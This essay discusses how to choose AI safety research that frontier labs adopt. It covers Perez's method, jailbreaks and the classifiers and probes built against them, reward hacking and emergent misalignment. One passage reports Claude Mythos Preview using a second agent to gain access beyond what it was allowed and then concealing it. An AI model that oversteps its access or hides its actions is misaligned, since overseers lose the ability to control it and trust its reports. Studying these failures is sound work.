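# Choosing AI safety research that changes what frontier labs do

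## The proposal and what Ethan Perez has said about choosing projects

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. Much of it now consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. There are many more experiments worth considering than people to run them, so researchers argue about how to choose. One proposal, associated with Ethan Perez, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, is that the best safety projects are those whose results a frontier lab will use when it trains, tests or safeguards its models. On this view, researchers should choose projects by how likely a lab is to use the results, and treat a published paper as a means to that end or a by-product.

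A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. "Production" means the training runs, tests and live systems behind the models a lab uses or sells. It excludes the many research experiments that never touch a product. "Adoption" means that a lab has started using a research result in production.

### From training run to released model

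A lab starts with pretraining. It feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the material was a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models (2026). (A system card is the report a lab publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safety measures.)

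A pretrained network can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant. Later training fixes much of this. The lab trains the network on examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning. In this step, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scores are based on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The lab can apply a safety finding at this stage, for example by adding new training data or changing what the scoring system rewards.

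A lab's staff and outside testers evaluate a model during and after training. They measure what it can do in dangerous areas such as hacking and biology, and they try to provoke bad behavior, which is called red teaming. Some of this has to happen well before public release, because the lab's own staff may use the model first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review that comes before internal deployment.

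Safeguards are protections placed around a finished model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 clearly show the distinction between a model and its safeguards because they have the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software. It gave Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers Fable 5 queries on some topics. As a result, Fable 5 scores only about as well as Opus 4.8 on evaluations where the classifiers trigger, as Anthropic reports in the card.

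A result can thus change a lab's training, testing or safeguards, and labs divide their teams in a similar way. Anthropic's *Alignment* page separates the people who develop training methods and datasets from those who work on evaluation and on the "safety structures" built around models.

### What Perez has and hasn't said

The proposal's claim that the best projects feed directly into a lab's training or safeguards does not appear in Perez's 2024 interview on choosing projects or in his long post of research tips from the same year. Nor is it in *Ethan Perez*, the page listing his research areas and past work as a mentor for MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. None of the post titles on his forum profile, which run to September 2025, suggests it either. He may well have made the argument in a talk, in forum comments or to the people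 he mentors. The written sources contain only a method for choosing projects, including one argument that gives the proposal some support.

The work he describes in that profile varies in how directly a lab could use it. He mentions introducing automated red teaming, showing that a model's written-out reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, discovering sycophancy in language models, and developing constitutional classifiers, a safeguard against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A lab can install safeguards like the classifiers. Most of the others are discoveries about how models behave, which have a longer route into production, if they have one.

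### The method in the 2024 interview

Perez gives the fullest account in *How I select alignment research projects* (April 2024), an interview with Henry Sleight, who then worked under him, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Perez describes two ways of finding a project. He can work top-down, starting from a problem he wants solved and looking for an approach. He also works bottom-up when he notices that a technique seems to work or that a model does something odd, and he investigates it further while figuring out what problem it might help with.

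His example of the second is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Perez knew that people in the field cared about this, but he hadn't ranked it against other problems or spent even half a day reading about it. He thought of a question to ask the models, tried it, got an interesting answer, and then had something concrete to discuss with colleagues. He thinks much of alignment research is stuck at the stage where people have talked about a topic for years but nobody has turned it into an experiment.

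In practice he mixes the two. The decision to work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, was top-down, but his team used early results to choose a technique. They could train the model itself to resist attacks, monitor it during use, or look for signs of trouble in its internal activity.

After the first idea, Perez spends about a day on experiments, writes up the results with the motivation, and sends the document to people inside and outside Anthropic. For a project he is still planning, he writes two pages covering the problem and why it matters, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. He wants readers whose views on AI safety he respects and readers who know how hard the experiments would be. He finds that the most useful comment at this stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it were extremely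 successful. He says Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, is especially good at giving this kind of feedback.

That test is the part of the method closest to the proposal, and one could sharpen it by asking whether a lab would do anything differently if everything worked. Perez doesn't put it that way. In the interview, "important" can mean several things, and it plainly means something other than use by a lab when he discusses model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw, so they can study it). He says one might ask which demonstrations would matter to policymakers, and check the answer with people who know those policymakers. A demonstration that changes a law could be a great success even if no lab put it into production.

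Slow experiments are his main red flag. If a single round takes more than a day, he can no longer run it overnight and read the results in the morning. A month of setup before the first experiment is worse. He names RLHF as a possible exception, since it probably took OpenAI's team many person-months to get any results. By default, though, he treats a long setup as a reason to look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal. This is a reasonable rule for finding out quickly whether an idea works, but it also limits which ideas get tried. RLHF is an awkward exception because it became a standard part of how labs train their models.

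Perez is just as impatient with projects already under way. He says researchers commonly get stuck on projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result. Continuing always looks useful compared with doing nothing, so he compares it with the best other project he could be doing. In one case, he had been paying a contractor, Surge, to write questions that test whether models express undesirable traits, such as a wish for power. Each round took about a week. He tried having a language model write the questions instead, had a working method within a weekend, and dropped his main project to pursue it. The method went on to produce hundreds of tests.

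Perez is more cautious about recommending the bottom-up style to beginners, who he thinks need a mentor to supply or check the overall direction. He also tells them to stick to one project. He estimates that a newcomer needs around 20 hours a week just to keep up with a project, so someone who works 20 hours contributes almost nothing and someone who works 30 contributes about ten hours of work. But he closes by saying that the field underrates trying things. He thinks too many junior researchers spend one to three months reading critiques of every direction when they could have run a first experiment in an hour. One commenter objected that the bottom-up style yields projects somebody else would have done anyway, and Perez answered that it suits people who think existing research agendas are promising but lack good execution.

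### Problems that have to be solved in order

Perez leans toward the proposal when he explains why he moved to adversarial robustness. Around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, hardly any alignment researchers worked on language models, and a researcher who chose projects opportunistically could find something new in a day or two. Each new generation of models brings back some of those opportunities. But by 2024, he says, there were "a bunch of safety problems that do need to be solved now" before labs continue to train larger and more capable models. He links this to the labs' responsible scaling plans, which commit them to having particular protections ready before a model reaches particular levels of ability. If jailbreaks still work when models become capable enough to help with serious harm, that harm will follow, so researchers have to work on problems in the order they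 will come up.

This is a top-down argument that depends heavily on the lab's schedule. A problem becomes a higher priority because a lab will soon need an answer in order to proceed safely, and the answer only helps if the lab uses it. That reasoning largely supports judging robustness projects by whether labs adopt their results, but it doesn't show that every safety project should meet the same standard. Perez made the case for a class of problems with a near deadline, and he added that robustness matters for longer-term risks as well. Those risks first drew him in. 80,000 Hours' profile *Ethan Perez* recounts that as an undergraduate he found the argument about AI's extremely large long-term effects compelling.

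### How much weight direction gets

Perez published *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* in February 2024, about six weeks before the interview appeared. It gives rough weights to the qualities he looks for in collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, with 45 points for speed of implementation and 25 for skill at making things work. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day judgment about which experiment to run next and high-level direction, which includes working out what research is important. Clear communication counts for 5%, and other qualities, such as being a good teammate, make up the last 5%.

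These weights describe people who work with Perez on highly experimental language-model research. He explains that he weighs execution more for junior collaborators because he often sets their direction. He also leaves project selection out of the post's practical advice, calling it "important but orthogonal" to the question of how to do research. So the 10% reflects how much of the choosing he expects a collaborator to do, not project choice's share of the whole job.

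The post does show how one-day prototypes are possible. Perez starts with the test that takes the least effort, sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If the results look promising, he adds worked examples to the prompt. He then tries best-of-N sampling, where the model answers many times and a classifier picks the best answer, followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest set of examples. Reinforcement learning is the last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code. He wants frequently repeated experiments to finish within about 16 hours. Someone outside a lab with access to a public model can do nearly all of this. It is also quite different from a production training run, where reinforcement learning is routine.

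### MATS and the Anthropic stream

Many newcomers encounter this way of working through MATS. Perez mentors in what MATS's *Anthropic* page calls the Anthropic stream, a group of Anthropic researchers who share applicants and often supervise projects together. Their topics range from robustness and the oversight of very capable systems to model welfare. The stream generally looks for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which is roughly the 70% from the tips post.

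Fellows usually choose a project after they arrive. The program opens with a session where researchers pitch projects they would like to see done, and fellows can pitch their own. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page describes a joint version of the stream in which dozens of people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations pitch projects. Fellows then get about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. Assignment begins in the second week, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Fellows therefore usually choose among projects that more senior people have proposed, with a week of quick experiments as their main evidence. MATS doesn't say how those people decide what to pitch, and gives no sign that a lab must be likely to use the work. One mentor, Scott Emmons, does advertise that OpenAI, Amazon and government AI institutes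 now use a jailbreak benchmark he developed.

MATS says that fellows in the stream often get funding and mentoring to finish their project afterwards, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". Anthropic also aimed for papers when it announced its own fellowship in *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research* (2024), which Perez also posted to his forum page. It wanted every fellow to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper within six months. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic asks for a public output, such as a paper submission, and reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers.

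This fits poorly with a proposal that ranks adoption above publication, although a lab can both publish a method and use it. A fellow can finish a paper in a few months. Anthropic's fellows work mostly with open models and public interfaces, outside the company's production systems, and they have little control over whether a lab later adopts their result. Many in the stream do get jobs at labs afterwards, and a fellow who hopes for one probably has good reason to prefer the project that will make a solid paper.

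*Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* is the closest Anthropic's own writing comes to the proposal, though it concerns a different group, which Mrinank Sharma led at its launch. It describes a team placed next to the organization that builds and runs Anthropic's safeguards, so that researchers can help decide which threats to prioritize, learn quickly whether their solutions work, and gain experience of "deploying safety techniques into production". The team planned to run some of its projects through MATS, so a fellow could write a paper on a problem raised by the people who run the safeguards.

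## How a safety finding gets into training, testing or safeguards

Constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of a safety result reaching production at Anthropic, and Perez helped supervise the work from the first paper on. Other findings have taken less time to change how labs train and test their models, but there is less evidence for these cases.

### Safeguards: constitutional classifiers

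*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of allowed and prohibited conversations, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, updates a harmfulness score with every token (a word or piece of a word), and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

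The prototype was robust but impractical. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The team then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. The classifiers used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 real conversations. The human attackers had spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results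 are weaker evidence about this version. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

Anthropic deployed the classifiers in May 2025, four months after the paper. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them running on Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic's scaling policy requires stronger protections for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such weapons. The company could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it turned the protections on as a precaution. Perez had already chosen to work on jailbreaks by the April 2024 interview, so it took at least thirteen months to go from choosing the problem to deploying a safeguard, at a company whose policy gave it a reason to want one.

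The first paper presented the added compute and refusals as acceptable. A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the same increases had made the system less viable to deploy. They had also found two kinds of attack that got past classifiers reading questions and answers separately. They first built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. They then added a first stage, a classifier that needs less compute, to screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the second. Because the first stage never refuses anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

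The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little computation. In the paper's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

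The labels used to train such a probe describe whole conversations, but the probe has to score a conversation before it ends, and harmful conversations often start innocently. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. They also concentrate the training penalty on the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring an innocent opening as harmless. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and a weighted average of their scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) decides the outcome.

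The table gives the paper's results for all four designs. A serious breach is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Added compute, relative to the old pair | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
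| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. Refusals fell less than the company's comparison of 0.05% with the original 0.38% suggests, because the old design's rate was already down to 0.073% by the time of these tests. The gain in robustness is the least certain. Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate they would have found between three and four, so luck could explain much of the difference. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

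The 0.05% figure comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on them. Such a test is good evidence of what the system would refuse, but the 2025 report on Opus 4 is stronger evidence of adoption.

### Probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design in the same month. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a Gemini model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe's result was uncertain, in 8% of cases, they sent the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

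Long inputs caused the most trouble. If a probe averages its scores over a whole prompt, a short harmful request barely changes the average when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The simplest averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The team instead used a probe that scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of long attacks despite being trained only on short prompts.

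Anthropic's error rates look better, but DeepMind picked a harder field, because a request for help with an attack can look a lot like what security staff and programmers ask every day. On DeepMind's test sets, the selected probe missed about 9% of plain short attack requests and 42% of those that another model had disguised, and it flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. They also say the findings directly informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, though the published error rates come from test sets, not the live system.

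Probes came from outside both labs. Kramár and colleagues trace them to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where, and probes took about ten years to become a safeguard on a commercial chatbot.

### Training: from emergent misalignment to inoculation prompting

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, such as promoting anti-human views, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. The effect matters to labs because reinforcement learning sometimes teaches reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing code that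 passes the tests without solving the problem. If this narrow cheating spreads in the same way, a few badly designed training tasks could make a model behave badly in many other situations.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a remedy, which is to add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when using the model. The researchers, from University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, ran their main experiments by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public interface. In the simplest demonstration, they trained a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model still often picked up the capitals but went on answering in English.

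Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code used in training. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the wider misalignment almost disappeared. They think the instruction makes the insecure code less surprising to the model, so training changes its general character less.

Anthropic probably didn't need the outside paper to learn of inoculation prompting, because it was working on the same idea. It published a parallel study on its alignment blog, which credits Tan and colleagues with the name. MacDiarmid and colleagues later applied the technique to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, according to Africa and Holmes in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

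Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, is the best evidence that inoculation prompting is used in real training runs. It lists the technique as "a backup mitigation for misaligned generalization". The main defenses are checking the training tasks for exploitable scoring before the run starts and monitoring the model's behavior during it. Anthropic says the check caught numerous problems but let some through, and inoculation prompting is presumably the backup for those. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic had already used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, so no more than about six months passed between the outside paper and documented use. This evidence shows that Anthropic uses the technique, but not how much misalignment it prevents in those runs.

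Inoculation may not prevent all of the unwanted behavior. Africa, who also co-wrote the first inoculation paper, and Holmes point out that the instruction is ordinary English, so a user who types something similar can bring the behavior back. In their tests on open models trained with one of the better existing versions of the method, typing the instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time. Their own version replaces the instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. This cut the figure to 8% or less, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. They also cite a 2026 result by Wong and colleagues that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which is a central use for it at a frontier lab.

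### Testing: activation oracles and the Mythos system card

*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a 2026 forum post, makes the most hopeful claim about work done outside the labs, that a good technique might reach the most advanced models "within weeks of being shared". Its main example is activation oracles, a method for putting a model's activations into words. According to the post, this method led to the "activation verbalizers" that Anthropic used to look for misbehavior in Claude Mythos Preview.

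The post describes how Mythos Preview used a second agent to gain more access than it was supposed to have, then concealed what it had done. The verbalizer's reading of the model's activations at that point included "cleanup to avoid detection", but the model's written reasoning contained nothing similar. Verbalizers sometimes make things up, as the post acknowledges, so investigators can treat such a reading as a lead but need other evidence to confirm it.

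The dates don't fit "weeks" very well. According to the post, the activation oracles paper dates from December 17, 2025, and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on April 7, almost sixteen weeks later, which is still fast. Anthropic must have run the tests before it published the card, so the true gap is shorter, though it's unclear by how much.

The post's other example counts against its argument. Anthropic also used emotion vectors, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to states such as calm or distress. The post dates the paper on these vectors to April 9, two days after the card, so whoever ran the tests had the technique before it was public. Anthropic therefore can't have picked it up from published outside research.

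It is also unclear how far outside the lab the activation oracles work was. According to the post, the work was done at MATS under Owain Evans, and many people in this line of work collaborated with labs or joined them along the way. The post doesn't list the paper's authors or say whether any of them worked at Anthropic. If some did, the technique was partly inside the lab from the start, which would be unsurprising given how many Anthropic researchers mentor at MATS. The case is decent evidence that researchers with contacts at a lab can get a testing method adopted quickly, but much weaker evidence that someone without contacts could do so by posting a paper.

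### What stops adoption

The money, speed or usefulness lost to a safety measure is called its alignment tax. The first classifier prototype had a 44% refusal rate, which no company would accept. DeepMind accounted for the alignment tax when choosing its probe. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A researcher who looked only at the share of attacks caught would have chosen a different setting, probably one that Google couldn't use.

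The tax also helps explain why labs adopted some of these findings faster than others. Inoculation prompting changes some text in the training data and needs no new data or training objective. A verbalizer runs during testing, where a mistake wastes an investigator's time but doesn't affect a customer. The classifiers add computation to every conversation they guard, and a mistake can block a legitimate user.

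Putting a safety finding into production also takes engineering work. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety research and production implementation are separate jobs at frontier labs. Researchers try out ideas, and implementers then fit them into systems where reducing harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS Research says that people outside the labs cannot study this implementation work, and that labs mostly give it to engineers they already employ. Its conclusions summarize impressions from interviews, but the safeguards papers support them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors and credits 15 of them with infrastructure or monitoring. Kramár and colleagues, a team of seven, thank 15 other people at Google for adding probes to Gemini.

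Some gaps in training also can't be seen from outside the lab. Anthropic reports that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training tasks were chats in which the model had no tools. Adding tools to those tasks, even tools that didn't help with the request, substantially reduced misbehavior when models acted as agents. An outsider could have discovered the misbehavior, but only someone who could see the training tasks could have noticed that they lacked tools.

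A lab will accept more overhead from a safety measure when it needs the measure to release a model. Anthropic deployed the first classifiers on Opus 4 for this reason, even though they added a moderate amount of compute. It limited the inconvenience by letting vetted customers apply for exemptions, and a version that added little compute came eight months later.

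## Estimating whether a project will change what a lab does

Someone choosing a project has to judge its prospects before the work exists. One simple way is to make four estimates and multiply them:

*value = chance the research works × chance a lab adopts it if it works × risk reduced if the lab adopts it × counterfactual share*

The counterfactual share is the fraction of the benefit that would not have happened without the project. It is 0 if another team would have given the lab an equally good method at the same time, and 1 if nobody else ever would have. Because the formula multiplies its estimates, one very low estimate is enough to rule out a project, however good the others are. A checklist that adds up points could still give that project a high score. Perez doesn't use the formula, but several of his habits produce evidence for its estimates.

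### Making the four estimates

A quick experiment, such as Perez's weekend trial of model-written test questions, is the easiest way to get evidence about whether the research will work. For slower projects, a researcher can list the last ten similar ones in their group and count how many reached a clear result. They also have to decide what "works" means. The first constitutional classifier prototype had a very high refusal rate, so a researcher could call it a failure, or a success with little chance of adoption, as long as they count the refusals against it only once.

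The best people to ask about adoption are those who would install the result and keep it running. A researcher can ask them what would stop them from using the method even if it worked. Polite interest is weak evidence that they will use it, while an offer of engineering time or a trial on real traffic is much stronger. It also helps to know whether the lab needs such a method before it can release a model. To estimate a base rate of adoption, a researcher could take twenty papers on the same topic from two years ago and count how many of their methods appear in system cards and risk reports. That count will probably be too low, since labs don't disclose everything they use.

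The risk reduced is the hardest factor to estimate. A researcher can split it into the share of total risk that comes from the problem and the fraction of that share the measure would remove. Perez values Redwood Research's comments that a project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded, which are in effect low estimates of the risk reduced.

Choosing between two projects requires only the ratio of their values, but some people have tried to estimate absolute values. Orpheus16 and danesherbs (2023), in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, ask for a believable story in which a project reduces existential risk. A comment on the post mentions danesherbs's numerical models, which use "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe. The commenter doubted that a solo project could be worth more than one microdoom and suggested nanodooms,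 which are a thousand times smaller. With eight billion people alive, one nanodoom is worth eight lives in expectation.

To estimate the counterfactual share, a researcher has to find out who else is working on the problem. Perez recommends a 30-minute chat with any group that seems to be doing the same thing. If the problem is the same and they have made progress, he would team up with them or move on. In 2024 he thought the overlap was almost always smaller than it looked, but he expected more overlap if the field grew, which it has. *How (not) to choose a research project* also recommends neglected work but concedes that one could call basically all of alignment neglected, so the criterion is only useful when applied to a specific question.

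You can learn from a chat who is already working on an idea, but not who will start next month. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published similar probe designs in the same month, and two groups developed inoculation prompting in parallel. If an idea follows naturally from a well-known recent result, its share is probably low even if nobody seems to be working on it.

The more a lab needs a result, the more likely it is to adopt it, but also the more likely its own staff are to produce it without help. Choosing projects only by how likely a lab is to adopt them therefore tends to favor work the lab would have done anyway. The exceptions worth looking for are problems a lab would gladly fix but has no one free to work on, and fixes it would use if someone else paid for the research.

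### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to compare a safeguard for a near-term problem with a project on a long-term one. The risk reduced by the safeguard is set at 1.

| Project | Works | Adopted if it works | Risk reduced | Counterfactual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, crowded topic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Long-term project | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
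| Safeguard, neglected topic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The long-term project scores twice as high as the crowded safeguard, even though a lab is 20 times less likely to end up using it. If the safeguard's counterfactual share were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the two projects would tie, and at 0.6 the safeguard would rank higher. They would also tie if the share stayed at 0.2 and the long-term project reduced risk by 5 instead of 10, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 5 or 10 is right.

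Small differences in score mean very little. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, then the ratio of two projects' scores, which combines eight estimates, is typically off by a factor of about seven. Without other evidence, a project that scores twice as high as another is better only about 64% of the time. The formula is more useful for deciding what to check next. In this example, half an hour spent finding out who else is building the safeguard could reduce the uncertainty more than another week of experiments.

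The formula also ignores timing, although many projects mainly help a lab adopt a measure earlier. One could include this in the counterfactual share by giving 0.25 to a project that brings a safeguard forward by six months out of 24 months of use. But that treats every month as equally dangerous, and the months after a lab releases a much more capable model probably matter more.

The formula gives no credit for effects on policy. A demonstration that persuades a legislature scores zero if no lab uses it. The formula covers only one lab, so a method that five labs might adopt needs five estimates. It also leaves out how much work a project takes, and a score of 0.12 for two years' work is worse than 0.08 for three months' work. Orpheus16 and danesherbs also ask whether the project could speed up AI capabilities or increase the risk. If so, the figure for risk reduced could be negative.

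### Would someone else have done it anyway?

The sharpest criticism of Perez's method also concerns the counterfactual share. The commenter who objected that somebody else would have done such projects anyway described the method as working forward from "what seems quick and easy" and paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter expected this to reliably produce papers and discussion of them, but "basically-zero counterfactual impact", with results unlikely to change how people think or what they build. If the commenter is right, the formula gives such a project a low score even when adoption is likely, because it multiplies the chance of adoption by a counterfactual share close to zero.

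Perez replied that a researcher who executes quickly and well could double the amount of good work on a promising agenda that too few people are pursuing. He accepted that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve. He attributed the disagreement to different views on whether alignment research is short of ideas or of execution.

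He also pointed out that he sometimes works backward from a problem, as with the sleeper agents paper, which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove bad behavior that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. According to the interview, that project began partly because his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of flawed model would be worth building. The criticism therefore applies to only part of Perez's work, though it is the part he says alignment researchers underrate.

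His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Doubling the work on an agenda mostly makes its results arrive sooner. That is valuable if a lab needs them before its next model, but much less so if they would have arrived in time anyway.

Neither of them offers data, but someone could collect it by taking the project pitches that MATS fellows leave unchosen and checking a year later how many another group has carried out. If most had been done, the commenter would be largely right about projects of this kind, and if most had not, that would support Perez. For finished projects, one could check how long the closest independent equivalent took to appear and whether any lab used the result in the meantime.

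The cases of adoption so far support both views. The parallel work on probes and inoculation prompting supports the commenter, at least for topics that several well-staffed groups are following. The work on jailbreaks better supports Perez. The problem was public and much discussed, yet his team and many engineers took over a year to deploy a defense. Even so, Anthropic's scaling policy would probably have forced somebody to build one eventually. A low share seems right for quick work on a popular topic, but "basically zero" is too strong when a few months can determine whether a model ships with protection.

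### Inside or outside a lab

A project's score can depend on where the researcher works. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a growing share of the work of making models safe is done by AI companies and by nonprofits that have more resources than universities and move faster.

In a 2026 forum essay, one writer guesses that when a frontier lab already takes the risks it creates seriously, its staff are 3 to 100 times more productive at reducing those risks than outsiders (mainly the safety community outside the frontier labs). Staff know which techniques the lab has tried, can see unpublished results, have more computing power and better models, and can get permission to put a technique into use. The writer concludes that an outsider who wants to make such a lab's models safer should probably join it.

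That range isn't based on any measurement, and its two ends lead to different advice. A lab that turns down one good applicant usually hires another, so much of what an insider does might have been done anyway. An outsider working on something neglected could easily do more good if insiders are only three times as productive, but almost nothing would make up for a 100-fold difference.

The writer still expects outsiders to matter a great deal, and guesses that the 500 best now contribute about twice as much as the leading lab. The writer thinks this could fall to half as much in the most critical period, because many outsiders will have joined labs by then, insiders will have better AI systems, and much of the remaining work will be implementation.

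Outsiders may have more to offer a lab that mostly neglects safety. The writer imagines one with 10 to 30 safety-minded employees who control about 3% of its computing power. They would be too busy installing safety measures to invent new ones, so outsiders could develop techniques on open models and hand them over. The writer still thinks trying to join those employees is probably better than helping from outside.

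Outside research can also reach every lab, whereas companies keep some of their own work from competitors. The writer guesses that this secrecy reduces the value of inside research by about 20%. A more persuasive argument for outside research is that outsiders are independent. A lab's staff may sincerely believe flimsy evidence that a model is safe, because they share the same assumptions and have money at stake. Outsiders can challenge that evidence publicly without risking their jobs or their shares in the company. On this account, outsiders contribute most by changing what a lab wants to do, and insiders by helping the lab do it.

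### Indirect routes

Jailbreaks are the essay's main example of outside pressure. The writer argues that labs made preventing them a priority because academics, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and people on social media kept breaking the models in public. If so, attacking models from outside may have improved their robustness about as much as working on defenses inside a lab.

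This is plausible, but the essay offers it tentatively and gives no account from inside a lab. Perez worked on the problem because of the labs' scaling plans, and the argument is compatible with that, since public jailbreaks showed everyone that ordinary safety training would not be enough. The example is weaker evidence of what any one researcher achieved, because so many people were attacking the models that most could have stopped without the labs noticing.

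The value of outside testing depends on who does it. People might suspect a lab of understating a model's dangerous abilities to avoid regulation, or of exaggerating them for publicity. Groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute have less reason to do either. A critical report from them can persuade governments, customers or the lab's own employees to ask for better protections. But testers usually need the lab's cooperation to access its models, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they publish.

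Regulation can make adoption compulsory. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already sets out risk-management steps for AI companies, and a technical finding can influence what such rules require. To score a project meant to influence regulation, a researcher would replace the chance of adoption with the chance that the evidence changes a rule, multiplied by the chance that labs then comply. A rule can also bind several labs at once. In another invented example, a demonstration with a 5% chance of producing a rule that four similar labs obey is worth as much as a method with a 20% chance of adoption at one of them, if everything else is equal. Rules take time to write and enforce, though, so this route suits problems some years away better than those a lab must solve before its next release.

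## Whether labs come to set the agenda and long-term problems are neglected

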